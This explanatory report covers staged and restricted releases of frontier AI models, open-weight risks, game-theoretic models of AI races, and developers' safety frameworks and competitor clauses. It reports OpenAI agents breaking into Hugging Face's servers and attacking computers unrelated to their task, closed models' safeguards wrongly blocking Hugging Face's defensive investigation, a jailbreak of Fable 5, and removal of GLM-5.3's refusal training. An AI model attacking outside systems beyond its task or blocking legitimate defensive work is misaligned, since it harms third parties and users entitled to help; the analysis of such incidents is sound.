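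How close GPT-5.5 came to Mythos Preview depends on the test. In *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), Axios cited a source who said GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par. AISI found a clearer difference when models attacked a simulated company network. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Epoch AI, a research group, explained part of the disagreement by noting that some benchmarks had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which GPT-5.5 nearly matched. The April version was much better at developing exploits, which are working attacks on a flaw.

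### One model in two versions

Anthropic changed what it restricted when it released the same underlying model under two names: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for Glasswing partners. Fable 5 uses classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When one detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into another model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Users therefore got nearly all of the model's abilities without the most dangerous ones, but biologists and security workers faced many false alarms.

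Amazon researchers soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more ordinary programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

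A provider can thus return a hosted model to an earlier stage within hours, a large advantage over publishing its weights. The episode also showed that there was no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate jailbreaks by the new capability an attacker gains, the range of tasks the technique works for, the effort needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Developers could also use an agreed scale to decide more objectively when to move a staged release forwards or backwards.

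Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 under the same arrangement in November 2026. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes, instead of waiting for an invitation to Glasswing. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much per token (the unit of text Anthropic charges for) as Mythos Preview did.

The gap between restricted and general models has narrowed in another way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the generally available Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards turned off, scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test. Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that only vetted organisations could use, scored 61.7% on the same test. Anthropic now relies on safeguards in its generally available models to contain abilities that it previously contained by limiting who could use a model.

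In November, OpenAI also chose a restricted release, giving a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its general GPT-6 Astra model trained for security research. OpenAI rated the model's cyber abilities "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the early users, and reports that Google is also competing for security customers. Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were also launch partners of Glasswing, so some large companies get early access from both developers. Government pressure has played a part too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that US officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

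### Why an open-weight release is final

All of these arrangements depend on the provider running the model, so none of them works once its weights are published. Deleting the original download does not remove copies that people have already made.

Some safeguards, above all a model's training to refuse harmful requests, are released along with the weights but are easy to weaken. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Anthropic modified the weights so that the model refused far less often but could still do most of its normal work.

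Other measures are only partly effective once a model's weights are released. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the provider has to find violators and enforce it. Watermarks are hidden signals that identify AI-generated content. The Partnership concluded in 2024 that providers could not yet build them into a language model's weights, and a user who runs the model privately can leave out a watermark that separate software adds. Research on models that stop working when someone tampers with their safeguards was still at an early stage.

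Filtering the training data is more durable, because a person who modifies the model has to teach it what it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing material related to biological weapons before training. The resulting models resisted extensive retraining on such material, but they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in a prompt. Filtering is less suited to preventing hacking, because it would be hard to remove the necessary knowledge without harming a model's ability to program.

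Open weights also help defenders. A company can keep its data private, adapt the model to its own systems and keep using it without the risk that the provider will change it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. Their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Programmes for vetted users meet some of this need, but only for defenders whom a provider has approved in advance.

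### Who is responsible after an open release

The Partnership on AI's 2024 work on open models divides the task of preventing, detecting and responding to misuse among several parties. Its checklist covers advanced models, the tier below frontier. It assigns a main actor to most practices and a secondary actor to some.

| Party | Main tasks | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Filter training data; test whether fine-tuning can remove the safeguards; publish documentation and safety tools; release in stages | Cannot recall the weights or see most private use |
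| Model adapter | Keep or strengthen the original safeguards; add protections for the new purpose | May lack money or expertise; a malicious adapter will ignore the advice |
| Hosting service | Review reported models and their documentation; remove models that break its rules; monitor models that it runs itself | Cannot monitor copies that people have downloaded |
| Application developer | Filter content; label AI output; monitor users and act against those who break the rules | Controls only its own product |

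Partnership on AI suggests that providers hold open models to a higher standard than closed ones before release, because providers have fewer ways to respond to problems afterwards. They would try to make the model misbehave by fine-tuning it, as an attacker would. A hosting service could also inspect a model's documentation before anyone can download it. The Partnership recognises that these inspections would be awkward for developers who publish frequent changes, and might make the service look like a publisher responsible for the content.

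This division makes sense for ordinary products. If a small company adapts an open model to answer medical questions, it knows its patients and purpose much better than the provider does, so it is the right party to test the answers. The division works poorly against a skilled criminal who downloads the weights, removes the safeguards and runs the model on private machines, because no hosting service or application developer is involved who could intervene. For the most dangerous capabilities, preventing harm therefore depends almost entirely on what the provider does before releasing the weights.

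For frontier models, Partnership on AI recommends on its website that providers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" before they consider publishing the weights. Open access may become viable later, as practices mature, if providers can demonstrate adequate safeguards. Partnership on AI gives no test there for whether safeguards are adequate. The 2024 checklist applies the advice to agents, so it would cover many of the open-weight models now available.

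### How much time restraint buys

One company's restraint holds a capability back only until the company ends the restriction or somebody else matches the model. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for almost nine months, but the public could download an equivalent after about six. Anthropic still restricts the unguarded versions of its Mythos models, so the useful comparison is with rival models whose safeguards are weak or removable.

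| Withheld model | Later model | Time after announcement | How close it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Brown University students' open copy, August 2019 | Six months | Same size, similar quality |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-5.5, hosted, April 2026 | Two to three weeks | Completed the simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, against 6 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026, with open weights planned for that month | Less than four months | Completed the same attack in 1 of 10 attempts |
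| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, open weights, August 2026 | About four months | Built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 |

The result for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models by a wide margin. On average it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, while they reached step 28.5. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a successful attempt does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

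GLM-5.3 came closer a few weeks later. The figures are from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's maker, and they cover one benchmark based on flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Other results offer some support for these figures. On a second Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (2026). The article also reports that CAISI rated GLM-5.3's cyber abilities very highly among open-weight models.

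Broader comparisons give a similar interval. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open models released by June 2026 trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI judged the overall abilities of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, in December 2025. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, but one open model reached that level sooner, at least on exploit development.

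A company acting alone can therefore expect to keep a dangerous capability out of general circulation for perhaps four to six months, and less if a close rival releases a similar hosted model with weaker safeguards. The delay may be longer if other companies follow its example. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted staged releases after GPT-2, and OpenAI now restricts its most permissive security models much as Anthropic does. Z.ai did not follow, and a single open release ended most of the advantage.

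A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair software. A flaw that a Glasswing partner found in May and repaired by July was of little use to someone who downloaded GLM-5.3 in August, if the partner's customers had installed the repair. But repairs have been slower than discovery. In October 2026, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described it as the point when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise.

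## Why competing developers may spend too little on safety

A developer that holds back a dangerous model for a few months loses sales, while most of the benefit goes to other people. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, argued that competition can worsen this trade-off so much that every company does less safety work than it would like. They also asked what would let rival companies trust each other to be careful.

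### Ordinary incentives and their gaps

Companies in most industries have selfish reasons to make their products fairly safe. Customers avoid products they know are dangerous, courts make manufacturers pay for injuries, and regulators set minimum standards. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early, but they generally don't compete by cutting back on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because these three pressures have made unsafe drugs too costly for the companies that sell them.

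All three pressures are weaker for AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and often the developer cannot predict its failures either. Many harms fall on people who never bought the product, such as defendants assessed by a biased program that a court bought. Liability works only if a victim can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. A company that cares only about profit therefore has no reason to count losses beyond its own bankruptcy. Regulators need detailed knowledge of a technology that changes quickly, and companies can move to another country. The EU and California have adopted rules since 2019, but these leave companies to set many of their own limits.

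These gaps would lead even a company without rivals to spend too little on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for profits, harm that falls on others, and competition with rivals for the prize. An agreement between developers can reduce this competition, but it gives them no new reason to care about harm to outsiders.

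Competition matters most when the company that finishes first earns much more than the others. A company that cuts its testing moves ahead of its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut their own. Once they have all done so, they are in roughly the same order as before but have more dangerous products. This is a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by not cooperating. A price war has the same structure, but the public gains from lower prices, whereas it bears much of the damage from a race to cut safety.

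### A worked example

Suppose two companies have nearly finished similar models. Each can release now or finish its tests first. The table shows one company's payoffs in arbitrary units, and the same table applies to its rival.

| The company's choice | If the rival waits | If the rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 1 |
| Release now, no penalty | 10 | 5 |
| Release now, penalty of 3 | 7 | 2 |
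| Release now, penalty of 5 | 5 | 0 |

Without a penalty, each company does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. Releasing earns it 10 rather than 8 if the rival waits, and 5 rather than 1 if the rival releases. Both companies can work this out, so both release and earn 5 each, although they would have earned 8 each if both had waited. Neither has to be reckless or badly informed for this to happen. A promise to wait would not help, since each company would gain by breaking it.

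Now suppose that any company that releases early loses 3 units through liability claims, lost customers or a fine. Waiting is better if the rival waits (8 against 7), but releasing is better if the rival releases (2 against 1). This is an assurance game, in which each company prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. If p is the chance that the rival waits, waiting is worth 8p + 1(1 − p) on average and releasing is worth 7p + 2(1 − p). The two are equal when p is one half, and waiting is better when p is higher. With a penalty of 5, waiting is better whatever the rival does.

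A penalty below 2 would not change either company's choice. A penalty between 2 and 4 would create an assurance game, in which each company does best to wait only if the other waits. Above 4, waiting would be the best choice whatever the other company does. A small fine may therefore produce no extra caution.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the example. The last column below uses the version with a penalty of 3. It shows how much each payoff would have to change, with the others fixed, to lower the required chance that the rival waits from one half to one third.

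| Factor | Number in the example | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p, the chance that the rival waits | None; a company compares p with the required chance |
| Shared upside | 8, when both wait | From 8 to 9 |
| Low exposure | 1, for waiting while the rival releases | From 1 to 1.5 |
| Low advantage | 10 for releasing alone, or 7 after the penalty | From 7 to 6 |
| Shared downside | 5 when both release, or 2 after the penalty | From 2 to 1.5 |

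The penalty affects two of these factors because it makes releasing less attractive whether or not the rival also releases. Exposure depends more on the market. If customers can easily switch suppliers, a company that waits while its rival releases can win them back, so it loses less. Companies can build trust by showing each other what they are doing. Trust also depends on the payoffs, because a company has more reason to expect its rival to wait if it knows the rival would pay a heavy penalty for releasing.

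Real companies face this choice again with each new model. Suppose each company waits unless the other has released early, in which case it releases early in every later round. A company that releases early first gains 2 units in that round (10 instead of 8) but loses 3 units (5 instead of 8) in each round that follows. Even without a penalty, waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least 40%. Askell and colleagues also expect repeated contests to be easier to solve than single ones. But they warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single contest, presumably because the loser would never get a useful chance to retaliate.

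The example simplifies what companies do. They can be more or less careful, and one may fall short by mistake. Its rivals may also disagree about whether it broke an agreement, so a misunderstanding could end their cooperation.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already described such a race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

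For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. A weaker team with a capability of 1.2 can beat it by lowering its safety level to 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.7. The chance of disaster is then 50% instead of 10%. When µ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh what a team can gain by taking risks.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, where no team could gain by changing only its own safety level. When µ is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

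| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger, and adding teams usually increases it. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

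Surprisingly, information about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would change who wins, so it has little reason to make one. When all capabilities are public, the leader knows how close the second team is and chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity toward that team. A leader that is only 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (an enmity of 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. This is true even if both teams are highly capable.

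More information sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams and both µ and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if all capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements, an effect the model leaves out. Complete ignorance was the safest case in the model, and they thought it close to the situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test results for each new model, so their situation is much further from complete ignorance.

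### When fear of disaster can stop a race

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly all economically important work. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but winning that way carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both sides, a figure based on expert surveys.

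Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Under the paper's formulas, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. These outcomes match those under penalties of 0, 3 and 5 in the worked example, but here fear of catastrophe replaces the penalty. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing.

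In the model, the race is a single decision and both states agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. Still, the paper concludes fairly cautiously that a pause can be in a state's own interest, but that the conditions for one currently look limited.

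Fear of catastrophe may restrain a company less than a state, especially when there are many competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms join. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

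*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about a race between two players. The risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both need not stop them from deploying unsafe AI, but well-designed private liability can deter them. This is because a catastrophe hurts careful and careless companies alike, while the penalty in the paper's worked example falls only on a company that releases early.

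Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that limiting firms' resources, for instance by restricting computing power, can backfire. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because each firm can spend more on both safety and speed. A firm can also make its rivals slow down by committing to slower, safer development, provided they believe the commitment.

### Why being able to see rivals can help

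*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Neither firm cares about harm to anyone else, so any restraint comes from self-interest.

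When risk is low, firms always race, because the profits from moving faster outweigh the danger. When risk is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms can keep pace with safety research. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. The boundaries between these ranges depend on how fast safety research advances (g), how quickly a firm's profits grow with its capabilities (α), and how quickly they shrink as its rival's capabilities grow (β). The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper is (1 − g)α. For example, if g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, so firms can hold back at lower risk.

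In the middle range of risk, the same technology and the same risk can lead firms either to race or to stay at a safe pace, depending on what they expect of each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a risk of 0.9, the leader considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If it expects the rival to keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 and racing 0.3448, so it races. If it expects the rival to slow down too after catching up, they can both stay at a safe pace and earn more.

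Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose each firm can see a rival's model only when the rival deploys it, six months after developing it. Suppose also that a restrained firm develops only as fast as safety research advances, which is half its top speed. A firm that secretly races for those six months then gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival can react. In some cases, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay between development and detection is short enough. An outside examiner who can see models before deployment would shorten that delay.

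This result seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice* because the two models cover different situations. In the older model, each team chooses its safety level once and can learn only how close its rivals are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can respond, so a firm that cheats risks starting a race that hurts it as well. The newer model is the better guide to what AI companies should disclose, because they also respond to each other's releases, often within weeks. The older result is still a useful warning about publicity that shows how close the race is but not how carefully each company is working.

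### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They paired participants online to act for rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more money. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

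Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60%, and 7 when it was 90%. In the two riskier groups, players would have done much better if both had always chosen Safe. But the 338 people in the main analysis chose Unsafe 56% of the time in each of those groups, compared with 64% in the low-risk group.

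Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% risk than at 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would influence their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one version of the analysis, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed versions of the analysis, and only for pairs who had both just chosen Safe.

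The experiment supports the idea that trust matters, because people tended to match what their rivals did. It cannot show that competition makes people less careful, since every player had a rival. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt many others. When leading language models played the same game, their strategies were more extreme than people's, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Simulated players may therefore be a poor substitute for human ones.

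### The "race to the top"

Anthropic's founders hoped to use competition to improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top". A company gains from adopting a responsible practice, so its rivals copy the practice to avoid losing out. Amodei's main example is recruitment. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why, and those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

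In the worked example, a reputational reward of 3 for waiting has the same effect on a company's choice as a penalty of 3 for releasing. But a company may earn the reward only if it is more careful than its rival. Suppose the reward raises the payoff for waiting alone from 1 to 6 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. A company would then wait if its rival released, but would still release if its rival waited, because its payoff would be 10 instead of 8. The likely result is one careful company and one fast one, and the more confident a company is that its rival will wait, the more reason it has to release. A race to the top therefore needs customers and employees to keep rewarding a practice after everyone has adopted it, or to punish companies that drop it.

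Amodei's evidence comes from his own company's recruiting, and rivals may give up little by copying a practice that wins recruits. A better test would be whether they copy practices that cost them sales, such as restricting access to models that are good at hacking. OpenAI has adopted that practice too, though partly under government pressure, and Z.ai has not. Reputation probably influences companies that compete for the same staff and customers more than it does a developer elsewhere that publishes its models openly.

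Customers also have little reason to punish harm that falls on someone else. Aditya Sinha made this point in a column for The New Indian Express about OpenAI agents that attacked computers unrelated to their task. Two chief executives had said that customers abandon agents that misbehave, but these agents attacked third parties, so customers had no direct loss to react to. The investor David Sacks had argued that liability already makes companies pay for misaligned AI. Sinha considered liability the right remedy, but it applies only after the damage.

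Amodei accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also recognises that a company has the most influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Trying to lead in order to gain influence therefore adds to the competitive pressure it is supposed to counteract.

### The assumptions that matter most

The pessimistic conclusion holds only if being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, because companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's work and avoid its mistakes. AI companies often match each other within months, so the rewards for being first may not last long. But with such small gaps, a company can also lose its place quickly, which keeps up the pressure even if the competition has no endpoint.

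Askell and colleagues' argument also requires that, beyond some point, money spent on safety speeds a company up less than the same money spent elsewhere. This can be true even though much safety work improves the product, since customers want a model that follows instructions and does not damage their files. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 also allowed it to sell a model that it would otherwise have kept restricted. Companies will do the profitable safety work anyway, so competition mainly threatens the rest, such as several more months of testing for a rare but catastrophic failure.

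The payoffs are also guesses, but many of the conclusions depend on their order rather than their exact size, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out. That paper also disputes the usual order. It argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the opposite case, in which both sides prefer racing together to pausing together because each would gain more by winning than it would lose by being beaten, and disaster is very unlikely. In the worked example, the payoff for waiting together would then be below 5 instead of 8.

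The companies would then have no collective action problem to solve, even if the public were still in danger. They would release early because they wanted to, and only an outside rule would change that. Two companies may also disagree about which situation they are in. One that expects a serious disaster may want an agreement, while one that considers disaster unlikely sees only lost income. Better evidence about the danger might settle that disagreement, but more trust between them would not. Askell and colleagues list correcting mistaken beliefs about AI risks among their four strategies for improving cooperation.

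## Release rules that depend on what rivals do

Several developers' safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, which makes the company's safeguards or pauses depend on what other companies do. A safety framework sets the safeguards a model must have based on its dangerous capabilities. An international pledge of May 2024 called on companies to publish such frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve.

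### From a test result to a release decision

A framework starts with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which severe harm becomes plausible. The company tests each new model against the threshold. If the model crosses it, the company must put certain safeguards in place, and named people then decide whether those safeguards are good enough.

The table compares three current frameworks: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April 2025; and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind published on 17 April 2026.

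| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Four, covering known and new chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" |
| Evaluation | Risk reports every three to six months, with extra analysis for much more capable models | Automated tests, with deeper studies if needed | Tests throughout a model's life |
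| Safeguard | Current protections or better; stronger ones recommended for the whole industry | Before deployment at High; during development too at Critical | Plans to reduce the risk, set out in a safety case |
| Sign-off | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |

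People exercise judgement at every step. OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but its Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence before making a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI had not specified how certain it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, similarly criticised Google's reliance on internal judgement.

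In August 2026, for example, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring the model's activity with a system that uses about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

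On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level, a rating it had never given a model before. It trained Astra to resist harmful requests more strongly and planned to release it first to a limited group of users. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI had launched the model and, because of high demand, stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Reaching the highest threshold therefore brought extra safeguards and a delay of about a month. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but it announced the rewrite only two weeks before rating Astra Critical.

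### OpenAI's clause for lowering safeguards

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that OpenAI's precautions prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. OpenAI can lower requirements only for the capability area concerned, so a rival's careless release of a hacking model would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons.

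OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. Finally, it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the 2025 framework singled out this clause. The conditions are fairly demanding as written, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and the clause does not require it to restore the old safeguards if the rival improves.

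The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient. This part of the framework does not require OpenAI to make a public acknowledgement or compare its safeguards with the rival's. OpenAI could therefore accept somewhat weaker protection because of a competitor without formally using the competitor clause.

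### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, made a much firmer promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. The May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed deployment only if a model was far enough below the relevant threshold or had the required safeguards. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments.

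On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to meet these standards regardless of what others did, citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

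Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for all developers. For models that could automate AI research, its own plans include ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, regular tests of its models' behaviour and outside review of its risk reports. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter. Each developer should make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor its own employees, including its chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic will not commit to meeting that standard alone. It thinks the best solution would probably be for outside bodies to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

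Anthropic promises to delay in some circumstances. These promises apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it has a significant lead |
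| All competitors that have such models, or soon will, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

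The last row is the most important, because leading developers are now often only weeks or months apart. If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, it must publish a comparison with its rivals and explain how this affected its decision. If rivals' risks play a major role in that decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the report. These requirements are useful checks on the company's reasoning, but they don't stop the release.

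The timing of the change invites criticism. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its newest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Anthropic therefore gave up its firmest promise just as the promise might have begun to constrain the company, which gives rivals little reason to rely on the rule that replaced it.

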